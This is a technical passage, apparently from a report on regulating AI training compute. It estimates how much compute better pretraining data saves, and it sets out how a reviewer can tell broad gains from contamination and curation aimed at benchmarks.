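Each tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points with the old corpus and 5 with the new one. Reaching a score of 52 takes 10^21 FLOP with the old corpus. The new corpus gives a score of 49 at 10^20 FLOP, and the remaining 3 points take 10^(3/5), or about 4, times as much compute. It therefore reaches 52 at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, a compute gain of 2.5. Reaching a score of 46 takes 10^20 FLOP with the old corpus and 2.5 × 10^19 with the new one, a gain of 4.

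Suppose curation took another 10^20 FLOP, and the old corpus needed none. At a score of 52 the gain falls to 10^21 ÷ (5 × 10^20) = 2. At a score of 46 it falls to 0.8, so a developer who wanted only one small model would have used less compute by keeping the old corpus. If five runs at the larger size share the new corpus, a fifth of the curation compute counts toward each, and the gain is about 2.4. For a run near the drafts' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, curation would hardly change the gain.

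A small error in the score can greatly change the estimated gain. If the new corpus's curve is off by half a point, the compute read from it is off by a factor of 10^(0.5/5), or 1.26, so the gain of 2.5 could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.2. The Apple study trained ten models on one corpus with different random starting points and data orders, and found a standard deviation of 0.24 points on the average of ten tests, but 1.1 points on MMLU alone. An average over many tests is therefore a much safer basis for a compute-equivalent gain than a single benchmark.

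The researchers resampled their training runs 4,000 times and refitted the curves each time to get a range. Such a range accounts for random variation in the runs but not for errors in the experiment's design, such as a learning rate (the size of each parameter update) that suits one corpus better than the other.

### The gain from DCLM's filter

The Apple study also makes it possible to put a figure on a well-known quality classifier. Its own method, which selects web pages that resemble benchmark questions, had a gain of 4.7 over unfiltered text on each of two pools. Over the DCLM classifier, its gain was 1.8 on one pool and 2.5 on the other. Dividing gives the DCLM classifier's gain over unfiltered text:

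4.7 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 2.6 on the pool from the DCLM contest

4.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 1.9 on Nemotron-CC

The division assumes that both comparisons used the same pool, tests and range of scores, and that the gains stay roughly constant over that range. The last assumption is doubtful in general, because each published figure is an average of ratios taken at different accuracies, and dividing one such average by another doesn't always give the same result as a direct comparison. In this case it does, since the study's appendix compares the DCLM classifier directly with no filtering and also reports 2.6 and 1.9.

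The averages hide very different results on the ten tests.

| Test | What it asks for | Gain on the DCLM pool | Gain on Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 1.9 | 1.3 |
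| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| WebQuestions | Short factual answers | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average score | | 2.6 | 1.9 |

A developer could truthfully claim either that this filter cuts compute tenfold or that it saves none. The measured gain also depends on the method of averaging. On the DCLM pool, the mean of the ten separate gains is 3.7, while the gain measured on the average score is 2.6.

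Neither figure is a gain over the raw web, because the "unfiltered" text in both pools had already gone through extraction, rule-based cleaning and some deduplication. Nemotron-CC had also gone through global deduplication and includes rephrased pages. Filtering probably adds less to it because its unfiltered version already beats the unfiltered DCLM pool at every budget. The figures include only training compute, but fastText scoring takes so little compute that including it would barely change them for a large run.

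### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment to estimate how much of the progress in pretraining since 2019 came from better data and how much came from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public corpus and one public model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer and training settings. The corpora start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and end with Ultra-FineWeb. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

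They trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used held-out loss on the same corpus to find the best one. They searched for good learning rates for most recipes but took OLMo 2's from its published instructions.

Because the corpora differ, Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Each point on their curves of score against compute is the average of at least three runs. To calculate the gain from a newer version, they took the 2019 version's score at a given compute budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer version reached it.

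| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Error range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The first two six-year gains apply at 10^19 FLOP. The figure of 15 is 1.57 raised to the sixth power, rounded. On these figures, better data saved 3.24 times as much compute as better recipes.

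Patel and Han also trained each of the 49 pairings of recipe and corpus once, using about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per run. A model that adds a recipe effect to a corpus effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, and that a developer therefore doesn't need a particular recipe to benefit from a particular corpus.

### How far the twelvefold gain can be trusted

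If the two gains were fully independent in units of compute, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44, but the joint gain is only about 15. The error ranges don't explain the difference, because over six years the low ends of the separate yearly rates multiply to about 26, while the high end of the joint rate gives about 20.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 88 per cent. Effects that add up in test scores multiply when measured in compute only if the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, and real curves bend, especially when scores are close to random guessing. Some of the remaining 12 per cent could also be interaction. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among changes to the model itself, where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7 but all the changes together gave 7.9.

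Data's share of the gain depends on which change comes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and corpus, new data cuts compute by a factor of 12 when it comes first and by 15 ÷ 3.7, or about 4, when it comes after the new recipe. The Manifund proposal for a similar experiment with old and new data and old and new algorithms would use a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Applied to Patel and Han's rounded figures, with averaging on a ratio scale, this gives about 7 for data and 2.2 for the recipe, so data is still well ahead, though by less than the headline suggests.

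The choice of Ultra-FineWeb as the final corpus probably also raises the measured gain from data. Its developers chose text for its effect on a model's performance, and the experiment then measured performance on similar kinds of question. By contrast, The Pile scored worse than the older OpenWebText, although it is larger and more varied, because much of its text is legal opinions, patents, program code and research papers, while OLMES mostly tests general knowledge in English. If The Pile had been the final corpus, the measured gain from data would have been below 1.

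The twelvefold figure also reflects much more than filtering. Between 2019 and 2025, developers crawled far more of the web and extracted the text better. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens were enough for these runs, since at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. But a larger crawl gives a strict filter more good pages to choose from. This experiment therefore doesn't isolate the gain from a new classifier, and the figures of 1.9 and 2.6 for DCLM's classifier are closer to measuring it.

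Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their ranges because they could tune only a few settings. They also warn that recipe changes made for stability may help only in bigger runs, and that strict data selection may matter less in those runs. The experiment is good evidence that public data improved faster than public recipes for small models on general-knowledge tests, but much weaker evidence about any single curation technique or the leading companies' private corpora.

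Even so, the yearly rate gives a sense of scale. At 1.51 times a year, it would take about eleven years of improvements in data alone for a run of 10^22 FLOP to match one of 10^24. It would take a little over four years at Scher and colleagues' threefold rate, which covers all efficiency gains together.

### Estimates of all algorithmic progress

The threefold rate is close to the estimate in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the loss formula above in which each year's methods make parameters and tokens count for more than they did before. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.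 (Patel and Han attribute a much wider range, from 1.5 to 64, to a threefold estimate by Ho and others.)

In this estimate, "algorithms" means everything except the amount of compute and text, so it includes better data, whose effect Ho and colleagues don't separate from the rest. Patel and Han's 1.51 isn't directly comparable with the 2.7, because the two figures involve different years, model sizes and measures. This makes them an unreliable basis for concluding that data accounts for about 40 per cent of progress on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text. A corpus that makes a model much better at school science may do little to improve its predictions of either.

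The trend in Ho and colleagues' data amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this to particular inventions and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. They attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to early transformers, and a factor of 3.7 to a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. Both gains grow with the size of the training run, and together they make up 88 per cent of the progress accounted for, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from smaller changes that help about equally at any size.

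Their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolations. But the pattern was visible in the experiments, where the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of the same effect, a design change equivalent to 1.1 times as much compute at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as much at 10^25 FLOP.

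This is compatible with Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than models, because their experiment doesn't measure the gains from the two inventions to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress. Every recipe they tested is a transformer, and they chose the best balance of parameters and tokens for every combination. The 3.7-fold gain for recipes therefore comes mainly from smaller changes, for which Gundlach and colleagues also found modest gains, less than tenfold in total.

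Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite a range of up to threefold for its effect from other studies and call it highly uncertain. They mention Patel and Han's experiment as a sign that newer corpora such as Ultra-FineWeb could have a larger effect. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained between their total and the 22,000-fold figure, and they list data selection as one possible source, along with better tokenizers, many small inventions and errors in their own extrapolation. An earlier version of the paper accounted for 6,930-fold and left a factor of only 3.2, so the remainder is too unstable to be a good estimate of data's contribution.

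The choice of baseline can also make the measurement misleading. Gundlach and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token, trained with more compute every year. Its gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. A regulator who tracked progress against an old baseline could therefore report rapid improvement in a year when nobody had invented anything. The same could happen with data if a regulator kept comparing new corpora with OpenWebText.

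*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a single constant multiplier is the wrong model but offers another explanation for the pattern: researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were working on ever larger runs. If so, a compute cap could lead researchers to look for methods that work well under it, and past data would understate how much they might find.

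### The argument that algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

Some people who work on language models go further than Patel and Han, arguing that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. Their main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 whose architecture and training set-up closely resemble those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, which they attribute to training data that match the abilities people test. They compare Llama 2 to a child who has never seen an exam, and Qwen3 to one whose parents have drilled them for years.

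The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because Qwen3 also trained on much more text. The argument also counts text and exercises that developers buy from experts or generate with other models. Even if it is right, it gives no separate figure for curation, which only selects from existing text.

Critics answered that Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which had been cited in support, supports the opposite conclusion. In the earlier version's figures, inventions unrelated to data explained all but about a factor of 3 over eleven years. The critics also qualified their own reading, because both papers measure loss on text and better data may mainly improve performance on tasks. The person who had cited the paper then withdrew their original interpretation.

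One of the paper's co-authors joined the exchange and said the team had not claimed that data fills the unexplained gap, or that the gap explains improvements in what models can do. In the co-author's view, many specific changes have produced many specific improvements that are hard to count in the same units. For a judge, this is a serious objection to converting every data gain into one number. DCLM's classifier, for example, produced a gain of 10 on one test and 1 on another.

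Another reply was that the distinction hardly matters for forecasting, since progress from data is still progress. But it matters a good deal for an agreement that restricts only some kinds of research. If most gains come from data, restricting only work on architectures and optimizers would leave the larger source of progress unrestricted.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

These estimates all describe public research or the period before 2026. A more recent series comes from inside OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out collection of its own code, which avoids comparing losses on different texts.

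Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

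It is not known how much of this improvement came from better data. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the chart has no axis for training compute. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in loss came from larger runs, so they also can't divide the rest between data and algorithms or express it as a compute-equivalent gain. Raschka expects some future progress to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mixture. Since OpenAI's held-out text is code, adding more code to the mixture would probably lower the measured loss even if the model improved at little else.

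Even the timing has an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep line shows one company catching up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises further doubts about the measurement, including that it uses little held-out text and that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Those models differ greatly in ability, so post-training must account for most of the progress between them.

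Pachocki wants developers to use such measurements for shared safety limits. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One advantage of basing an agreement on loss is that the limit would count a better corpus, a better algorithm and a larger run in the same way, so nobody would have to work out which of them caused the improvement. To measure the contribution of data, OpenAI would have to train its old and new recipes on its old and new corpora, as Patel and Han did with public ones.

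## Telling broad gains from curation aimed at benchmarks

A compute-equivalent gain depends on the tests used to measure it, and a corpus can raise test scores for four reasons. The first is contamination, where the training data contain test questions or answers. The second is explicit targeting, where the developer selects text because it resembles a test. The third is implicit targeting, where the developer tries many filters or mixtures and keeps whichever scores best, so the data drift towards the tests without anyone intending it. The fourth is broad improvement, where the text makes the model better at most tasks.

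Benchmark-targeted curation can be explicit or implicit. A judge applying the MIRI agreement has to distinguish both kinds from a broad improvement, because the draft permits specialised research that doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. The judge can often tell which of these caused a gain by changing the test questions, although the pattern in this table has exceptions.

| Cause of the higher score | Same questions, reworded | New questions of the same kind | Unrelated tests |
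|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Gain often disappears | Gain sometimes remains | Gain disappears |
| Explicit targeting of a few tests | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
| Implicit targeting | Gain remains | Gain mostly remains | Gain shrinks |
| Broad improvement | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |

### Contamination

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a leaked test can distort results. The team trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Models trained with ten copies or fewer solved almost none of the problems, but scores jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did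 no better than clean ones, so they had memorized the solutions without getting better at mathematics.

The loss on the test solutions reacted much sooner. For almost every model, one copy of the test set pushed this loss below the lowest value the fitted curve can reach for clean text with any amount of compute. For the largest model, that copy made up about 0.02 per cent of the training text. A judge who calculated a compute-equivalent gain from this loss would get infinity. The curve is an extrapolation from small models, but the example shows why a judge should check for contamination before calculating any gain.

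The usual check is to search for long strings of text that appear in both the test and the corpus. For example, *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, searches for shared strings of 13 or 20 tokens. It then sorts the test questions into four overlapping groups by how much of each question matches, and reports an effect only if it is statistically significant in all four. It found an effect on one benchmark, for one of the two models, and only with the 13-token strings.

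String matching can't find a reworded question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 per cent of its pretraining data for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained such a function with different variable names and a different method. It found at least one such match for every MBPP exercise and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of harder programming tasks. The best standard decontamination method removed 6.5 per cent of the confirmed matches.

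Contamination of this kind can also raise scores on questions that never leaked, so holding back half of a benchmark is a weak test of generality. The team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Reworded versions of the questions had a similar effect. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points when the team mixed them in at 4 items per 10,000, which was their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but the model was guessing on those, so an improvement would have been hard to detect.

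Later training weakens the effect of contamination but does not reliably remove it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the effect of leaked questions partly fades as training continues, but for questions repeated 144 times it was still statistically significant at the end.

### Explicit targeting and the BETR study

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the Apple study that reported the compute gains for DCLM's filter, mainly tested explicit targeting of benchmarks. The researchers argued that developers already choose data by its effect on benchmarks, and asked what happens if they do so openly. They called their method benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR).

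1. The developer collects example questions from the target benchmarks, using the training sets that come with them and not the test questions. The main version used more than 14,000 examples from ten benchmarks, in equal numbers.
2. An encoder turns each example and each page in a sample of 10 million web pages into an embedding.
3. For each example, the software ranks all 10 million pages by similarity.
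4. Each page's score is the best rank that any example gives it.
5. The developer trains a fastText classifier to separate the top tenth of the sample from the rest.
6. The classifier scores the whole corpus, and the developer keeps the top 10 per cent of the tokens.

Each page's score is its best rank by similarity to any one example, so lower scores are better. Suppose a page about yeast ranks 40th for a question on why bread rises and several millionth for every question about history. It scores 40. A news page that ranks around 900,000th for every question scores 900,000, even though its average rank is better. To reach the top tenth, a page had to be among roughly the 200 closest to at least one example. Using the best rank worked much better than rewarding pages for moderate similarity to many examples, with average test scores of 62.2 and 58.2 respectively. Few of the selected pages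 look like exam questions. Even the top-ranked pages had a similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest example, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The researchers trained more than 500 models on 11 datasets, with compute budgets from about 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. They also trained larger models to see whether the gains carried over to other tasks. One version of BETR targeted the ten standard tests the study used to measure compute gain, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Another targeted 39 other tests, such as law-school admission questions, reading comprehension and logic puzzles, and the researchers did not use results on the ten standard tests to refine it. The table shows average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

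| Training data | DCLM pool, ten standard tests | DCLM pool, 39 other tests | Nemotron-CC, ten standard tests | Nemotron-CC, 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

On both pools, the version aimed at the ten tests scored highest on them and came third on the others. On the DCLM pool, its score of 44.2 on the other tests matched that of unfiltered text, so its compute-equivalent gain on them was about 1. Within that average, language understanding improved from 44.2 to 47.7, while symbolic problem solving fell from 22.5 to 20.8. On Nemotron-CC, the same method beat unfiltered text by 3.5 points on the tests it hadn't targeted, so narrow targeting can also bring a fairly broad gain, depending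 on the starting text.

Targeting one test at a time shows how precisely the method works. The models trained this way also had 7 billion parameters but were trained on only 140 billion tokens from the DCLM pool.

| Text selected for | MMLU (knowledge) | TriviaQA (trivia) | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test (unfiltered) | 27.4 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 74.1 |
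| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 75.1 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 17.3 | 82.6 |
| All ten tests | 48.9 | 40.4 | 81.3 |

Selecting pretraining data for PIQA halved the score on TriviaQA and left the MMLU score close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A developer who reported only the PIQA result would appear to have a better corpus.

The size of the gain also varies by test. Compared with no filtering, selecting Nemotron-CC text for all ten tests gave a compute-equivalent gain of 10.4 on ARC-Easy and only 1.8 on WinoGrande. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is found in particular documents, as school science is. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, a skill it can pick up from almost any text.

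None of this depends on leaked test questions. Removing text that overlapped with the tests changed the average from 62.5 to 62.3, and using the real test questions rather than the training examples to select pages gave 62.4 instead of 62.3. Both differences are within the random variation between runs. A clean decontamination report therefore does not rule out targeting. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a later method of this kind, which takes its target examples from the training and validation sets of six benchmarks and includes a check that none overlaps with a test question. The check is sound, but the developers still chose the data to suit those benchmarks.

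Developers can aim a mixture in the same way by choosing the text they evaluate it on. A mixture that Yuan and colleagues optimized for a specialised target beat RegMix's mixture by 5.2 points on the related tasks.

### Implicit targeting through repeated trials

Few developers feed benchmark questions into a filter as BETR does, but many choose a filter by its benchmark results, as DCLM's organisers did when they compared sets of positive examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting, because each round of testing leaks a little information about the benchmark into the developer's decisions. It can happen even if the finished corpus contains no test questions and the developer never thought of the work as targeting a benchmark.

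Part of the resulting gain is luck. If a developer tries several equally good filters, and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of σ, the best score will beat the true value by about 1.8σ for 16 filters and 2.5σ for 100. With the Apple study's figures for random variation, the best of 100 such filters would appear 0.6 points better on the average of ten tests and 2.8 points better on MMLU alone. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, a 2.8-point lead due entirely to chance would look like a compute-equivalent gain of 3.6.

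Repeating the winner's training run with new random starting points exposes that luck but not the rest of the effect. Some filters do supply more of the material that the benchmarks test, and a developer who picks filters by score will tend to choose them. Nait Saada and colleagues found signs of this when they plotted the embeddings of filtered web pages. For each popular set of positive examples they tried, pages with high classifier scores lay closer to common benchmarks than ordinary web pages did.

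Choosing by score can make the true result worse. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes AI agents that produced candidate solutions to a pattern-finding problem in DNA. The researchers picked the candidate that scored best on a small test, then scored it on a fuller test. In one pool, the more candidates they chose from, the lower the winner scored on the fuller test, because a few candidates did very well on the small test for the wrong reasons. In a second pool without such candidates, choosing from more candidates raised the winner's score on the fuller test until it levelled off.

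AI agents can now run these trials for data curation too. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), agents repeatedly selected training data, trained a model and read its scores on a fixed set of tests. With small amounts of data, they matched strong human-designed selection methods. They often raised the score by adjusting an existing rule and seldom tried a different kind of method. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) gives agents a similar task in several subject areas at once and adds separate benchmarks to check whether the gains generalize. Such checks are more necessary when agents run the trials, because an agent can test hundreds of variants in the time a person needs for ten.

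*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) estimates how much of the field's apparent progress comes from preparing models for tests. It compares 56 models from before and after November 2023. For the same training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The newer models' lead disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

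Question format seems to explain much of the difference on MMLU. The usual versions of ARC and HellaSwag measure the probability a model assigns to the text of each answer, and the newer models had no lead on them. When the team rewrote those questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models took a large lead. When the team removed the letters from MMLU, the newer models' lead there disappeared. The newer models had got better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

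Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best score available at each level of compute, before and after November 2023. Fine-tuning shrank the area between the two curves to a sixth of its original size. This suggests that a good part of what looked like more efficient training was preparation for the tests. But the area doesn't convert into a compute ratio, so the result doesn't mean that true compute-equivalent gains are a sixth of the reported ones. The study also doesn't isolate implicit targeting, because developers had deliberately trained some of the newer models on instructions and exercises.

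### Why the line is one of degree

A judge can't simply allow targeted curation and restrict general curation, because BETR is both. On ten tests that it had not targeted, the version of BETR aimed at 39 tests had a larger gain than DCLM's filter, which most people would describe as a general quality filter. The compute-equivalent gains over no filtering were 3.1 for BETR and 2.6 for DCLM's filter on the DCLM pool, and 3.0 and 1.9 on Nemotron-CC.

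The gains depended on the number and variety of the targets. The average on the ten standard tests hardly changed when the researchers went from targeting one of the 39 tests to targeting five, then rose steadily as they added more. But even the version aimed at all 39 did poorly on some tests. On PIQA, its compute-equivalent gain was only 0.5 on one pool and 0.4 on the other, so a developer would have needed about twice the compute to match unfiltered text.

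Every filter has a target, because nobody can rank a proof, a poem and a news report without deciding what the model is for. Developers who used Wikipedia as the positive examples were targeting Wikipedia, and FineWeb-Edu targeted a school curriculum. A target's name doesn't show how broad its effects will be. When the Apple researchers used BETR to select pages similar to other kinds of text, the average on the ten tests was 52.3 for program code, 55.9 for Wikipedia and 60.4 for a collection of mathematics exercises, compared with 56.0 for no filter. A reviewer would probably have expected Wikipedia to be a broader target than the exercises.

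Comparing the selected pages also doesn't show whether a gain is broad or comes from aiming at benchmarks. DCLM's filter and the version of BETR aimed at 39 tests shared only 32 per cent of their selections but produced models with nearly the same scores. The two versions of BETR shared more, 47 per cent, but produced models with different strengths.

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It distinguishes gains that last however long training continues from gains that only help the model reach the same performance sooner. It argues that curation can produce a lasting gain only if the original text differs from what the developer wants the model to do. If the two already match, a model trained on all the text will eventually do at least as well as one trained on a selection.

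They tested this by further training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages. With other pages from the same collection as the target, the best selection method scored 17.5 on eight tests, little better than the 17.2 from using all the text. With a set of mathematics exercises as the target, the same method scored 31.3 on the same pages. Most of the improvement was in arithmetic and word problems. The GSM8K score rose from 4.3 to 21.2, while the score on a set of science and mathematics questions from MMLU rose only from 20.4 to 20.8. On this account, a lasting improvement always favours some target, and a judge should ask how broad that target is.

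### A protocol for testing generality

A reviewer can measure how broad a gain is with a few checks, each of which misses something that another catches. The developer should hand over a final version of the data before the checks begin, so that the results can't influence it.

Held-out tests are the most direct check on targeting. The reviewer picks benchmarks the developer never used and compares models trained on the old and new data. BETR's narrow version would have failed this check on the DCLM pool. A single held-out test isn't enough, though. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained 3.3-billion-parameter models on text selected for either a set of seven tests or a different set of three. On the set of three, both selections beat a random one by similar amounts, so a reviewer using only those tests would have seen what looked like a general gain. On the set of seven,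 text selected for those tests beat the random selection by 1.8 to 3.3 points, while text selected for the other three scored about 1.7 points below the random selection.

Newly written questions catch contamination, including reworded benchmark questions in the training data, because they didn't exist when that data was collected. They do little to detect targeting if they imitate an old benchmark, since a model trained on data chosen for that kind of question will answer new ones just as well. The questions must also stay private, because once they appear on the web, the next crawl collects them and the reviewer has to write more.

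The tests should come from several families, such as factual knowledge, reading, common sense, mathematics, code and everyday conversation. Each family needs a separate result because an average can hide trade-offs like the one between PIQA and TriviaQA. If the models are too small to do better than guessing on a test, an unchanged score is not evidence that a gain is narrow. The tests also can't cover abilities that nobody thought to test.

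Prediction loss is useful even for models that are too weak to answer the questions. The reviewer collects private text in many genres, all written after the developer assembled the corpus, and measures both models' loss on each genre. The text can't have leaked, and the reviewer doesn't need questions or an answer key. This check would have shown that training on FineWeb-Edu led to worse predictions of tweets and Reddit posts. It can also give a false alarm. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, strict filters raised test scores while the loss on the reference text got worse, so a poor result on some genres doesn't mean that a gain on tests isn't real. The reviewer should consider the results genre by genre and avoid combining them into a single verdict.

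Reviewers should request a record of the variants tried for any quality classifier. This record is also the best defence against implicit targeting, because reviewers can use the number of trials to estimate how much of the winner's lead could be due to chance. It should include trials run by AI agents, which can log every step automatically. However, a developer can leave out failures, and no record covers what the developer learned from other people's published trials on the same benchmarks.

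Replication by another team removes luck in the training runs and errors in the original set-up. The second team should use a different pool of web text as well as new random starting points. But a narrow gain can replicate perfectly. BETR's lead on its ten target tests appeared on both pools, but on the other 39 tests it did no better than unfiltered text on one pool and clearly better on the other. A team that repeated only the measurement on the target tests would have missed this difference.

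Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning both models on the same practice material before testing them, which removes the advantage of having seen the format. Three passes through 200 million tokens of mathematics problems would take only about 2 per cent of the compute needed to pretrain one of the small test models that Penedo and colleagues used. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer version of the method that works where no suitable practice material exists. The procedure can also expose heavy contamination. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on practice problems lowered the loss on the MATH test for clean models but raised it for models that had seen more than ten copies of the test, because those models forgot the memorized solutions.

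A lead that vanishes after fine-tuning may still have been real. If the new corpus taught one model arithmetic properly and the practice material then taught it to the other, the two will end up equal. This is a smaller problem for a regulator than it seems, because an advantage that anyone can reproduce with a little fine-tuning is equivalent to only a little extra compute. A more serious gap is that the Apple researchers did not check whether their gains survive post-training, and a reviewer who tests only pretrained models won't learn whether they do.

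### A fourfold claim that shrinks

Suppose a developer reports that a new filter raises the average on ten tests by 3.0 points, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points. The claimed gain is then equivalent to using 10^(3.0/5), or about 4, times as much compute. The reviewer retrains the models and runs more tests on them, with the hypothetical results below.

| Test | Lead of the new data | Points per tenfold compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
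|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tests, as reported | 3.0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Same ten tests, new training runs | 2.5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Newly written questions in the same styles | 2.0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Twenty held-out tests | 0.7 | 4 | 1.5 |

The half-point lost in the new runs had probably been luck, since the developer had picked the best of several filters. The loss of the next half-point suggests that some of the old questions had leaked into the training data. Most of the remaining drop comes from curation that targeted the benchmark, explicitly or not.

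With three training runs per corpus and the random variation measured in the Apple study, the range for the last gain is about 1.2 to 1.9, which rules out both a fourfold general gain and no gain. At the threefold yearly rate of progress that Scher and colleagues use, a gain of 4 equals about fifteen months of progress, and a gain of 1.5 equals between four and five months. A judge might reasonably call only the fourfold gain dramatic.

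The reviewer should still check the results for each family of tests. Suppose the twenty tests divide equally into five families, with leads of 2.4 points in science, 0.8 in reading, 0.8 in mathematics, zero in common sense and −0.5 in code. The average lead is 0.7 points, but in science alone the gain is 10^(2.4/4), or about 4. The developer's figure was accurate for science but was wrongly presented as a general gain.

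### When the narrow skill is dangerous

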